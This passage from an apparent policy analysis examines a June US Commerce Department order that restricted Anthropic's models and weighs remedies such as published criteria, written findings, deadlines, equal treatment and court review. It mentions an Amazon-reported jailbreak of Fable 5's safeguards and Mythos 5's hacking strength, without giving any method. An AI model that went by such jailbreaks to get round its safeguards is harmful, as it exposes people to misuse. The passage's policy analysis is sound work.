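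Neither court ruled on the June export order. Some facts suggest that officials singled Anthropic out. They restricted only its models, although OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could reproduce the results in the Amazon report. They gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw two products, but later asked OpenAI to stagger a launch.

Other facts suggest that the action against Mythos 5 was legitimate. The warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors, and the order came from the Commerce Department, not the Pentagon. Anthropic itself said Mythos 5 was better at hacking than any other model. Officials also restricted GPT-5.6 two weeks later, though more gently, perhaps because OpenAI cooperated. Even the Center for American Progress, which is very critical of the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

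One court has found that this administration punished Anthropic for its opinions, but the public evidence does not establish that it did so again in June. Without published criteria or reasons, officials who acted for good reasons cannot easily show it. Rothrock argues that if the withheld records contain fair criteria that officials applied evenly, releasing them would do the government little harm.

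The secret choice of trusted partners is also open to abuse. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of an administration that gives the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, access to a powerful new model before an election. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders could not detect it while the list of partners is secret.

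### What the proposed remedies would have changed in June

With published criteria, Anthropic would have known before the launch how well Fable 5's safeguards had to work. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could use a temporary category of export controls to list the technical features that concern it, and this would apply to every developer. A standard that tolerated some minor jailbreaks might have prevented the order, though Anthropic and the officials could still have disagreed about whether the Amazon jailbreak was minor.

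A requirement for **written findings** would have made Lutnick state the harm he feared, his evidence and what would end the order. Anthropic could then have started on the right remedy that weekend. Just Security similarly urged Commerce to issue public guidance on the threat and the steps needed to remove it. Officials could put secret evidence in a classified annex.

Independent testing of the Amazon technique on harder tasks might have settled the main factual dispute within days. If the technique had failed, the jailbreak would have been a poor reason for the shutdown, and if it had worked, Anthropic would have had trouble calling the finding minor. Testing would not have resolved the suspicion that a China-linked group had used Mythos, which was for intelligence agencies to investigate.

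**A deadline** of 45 or 90 days, like those in the FRONTIER Act, would not have shortened the order, which lasted 18 days. It might still have strengthened Anthropic's position in the talks, because the company would have known the order would lapse unless officials justified it. A 14-day limit would have made officials justify it by 26 June, when they were ready to restore only Mythos 5, and only to approved organisations. A minimum notice period would have helped customers, but officials could fairly object that attackers would use the time too.

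An equal-treatment rule would have required officials to apply the same test to GPT-5.5. They would then have had to restrict it too, explain what made Fable 5 more dangerous, or leave both available. Such a rule can make a bad decision worse, because officials determined to block one model might block several to appear fair. Officials also could not have recalled Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that reproduced the same results.

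**Court review** came too late in June. Legion sued 11 days after the shutdown, and the order ended a week after that. A statute could require a hearing within seven days at which the government must justify its order. Under that rule, a judge would have seen the government's evidence by 19 June, and could have examined secret material in private. Judges often defer to the government on national security, so Anthropic might still have lost, but officials would have had to defend their reasons under oath.

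The Center for American Progress also proposes letting Congress override a restriction. An override would be too slow for an order that lasts 18 days, but could help against one that officials keep renewing. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Mark and Scher want much stricter control of AI than Kessler does, and worry that ordinary administrative procedure is too slow for it. Most of these safeguards could follow an emergency order instead of delaying it. Officials could stop a release on Friday, give written reasons on Monday and defend them in court by the following Friday.
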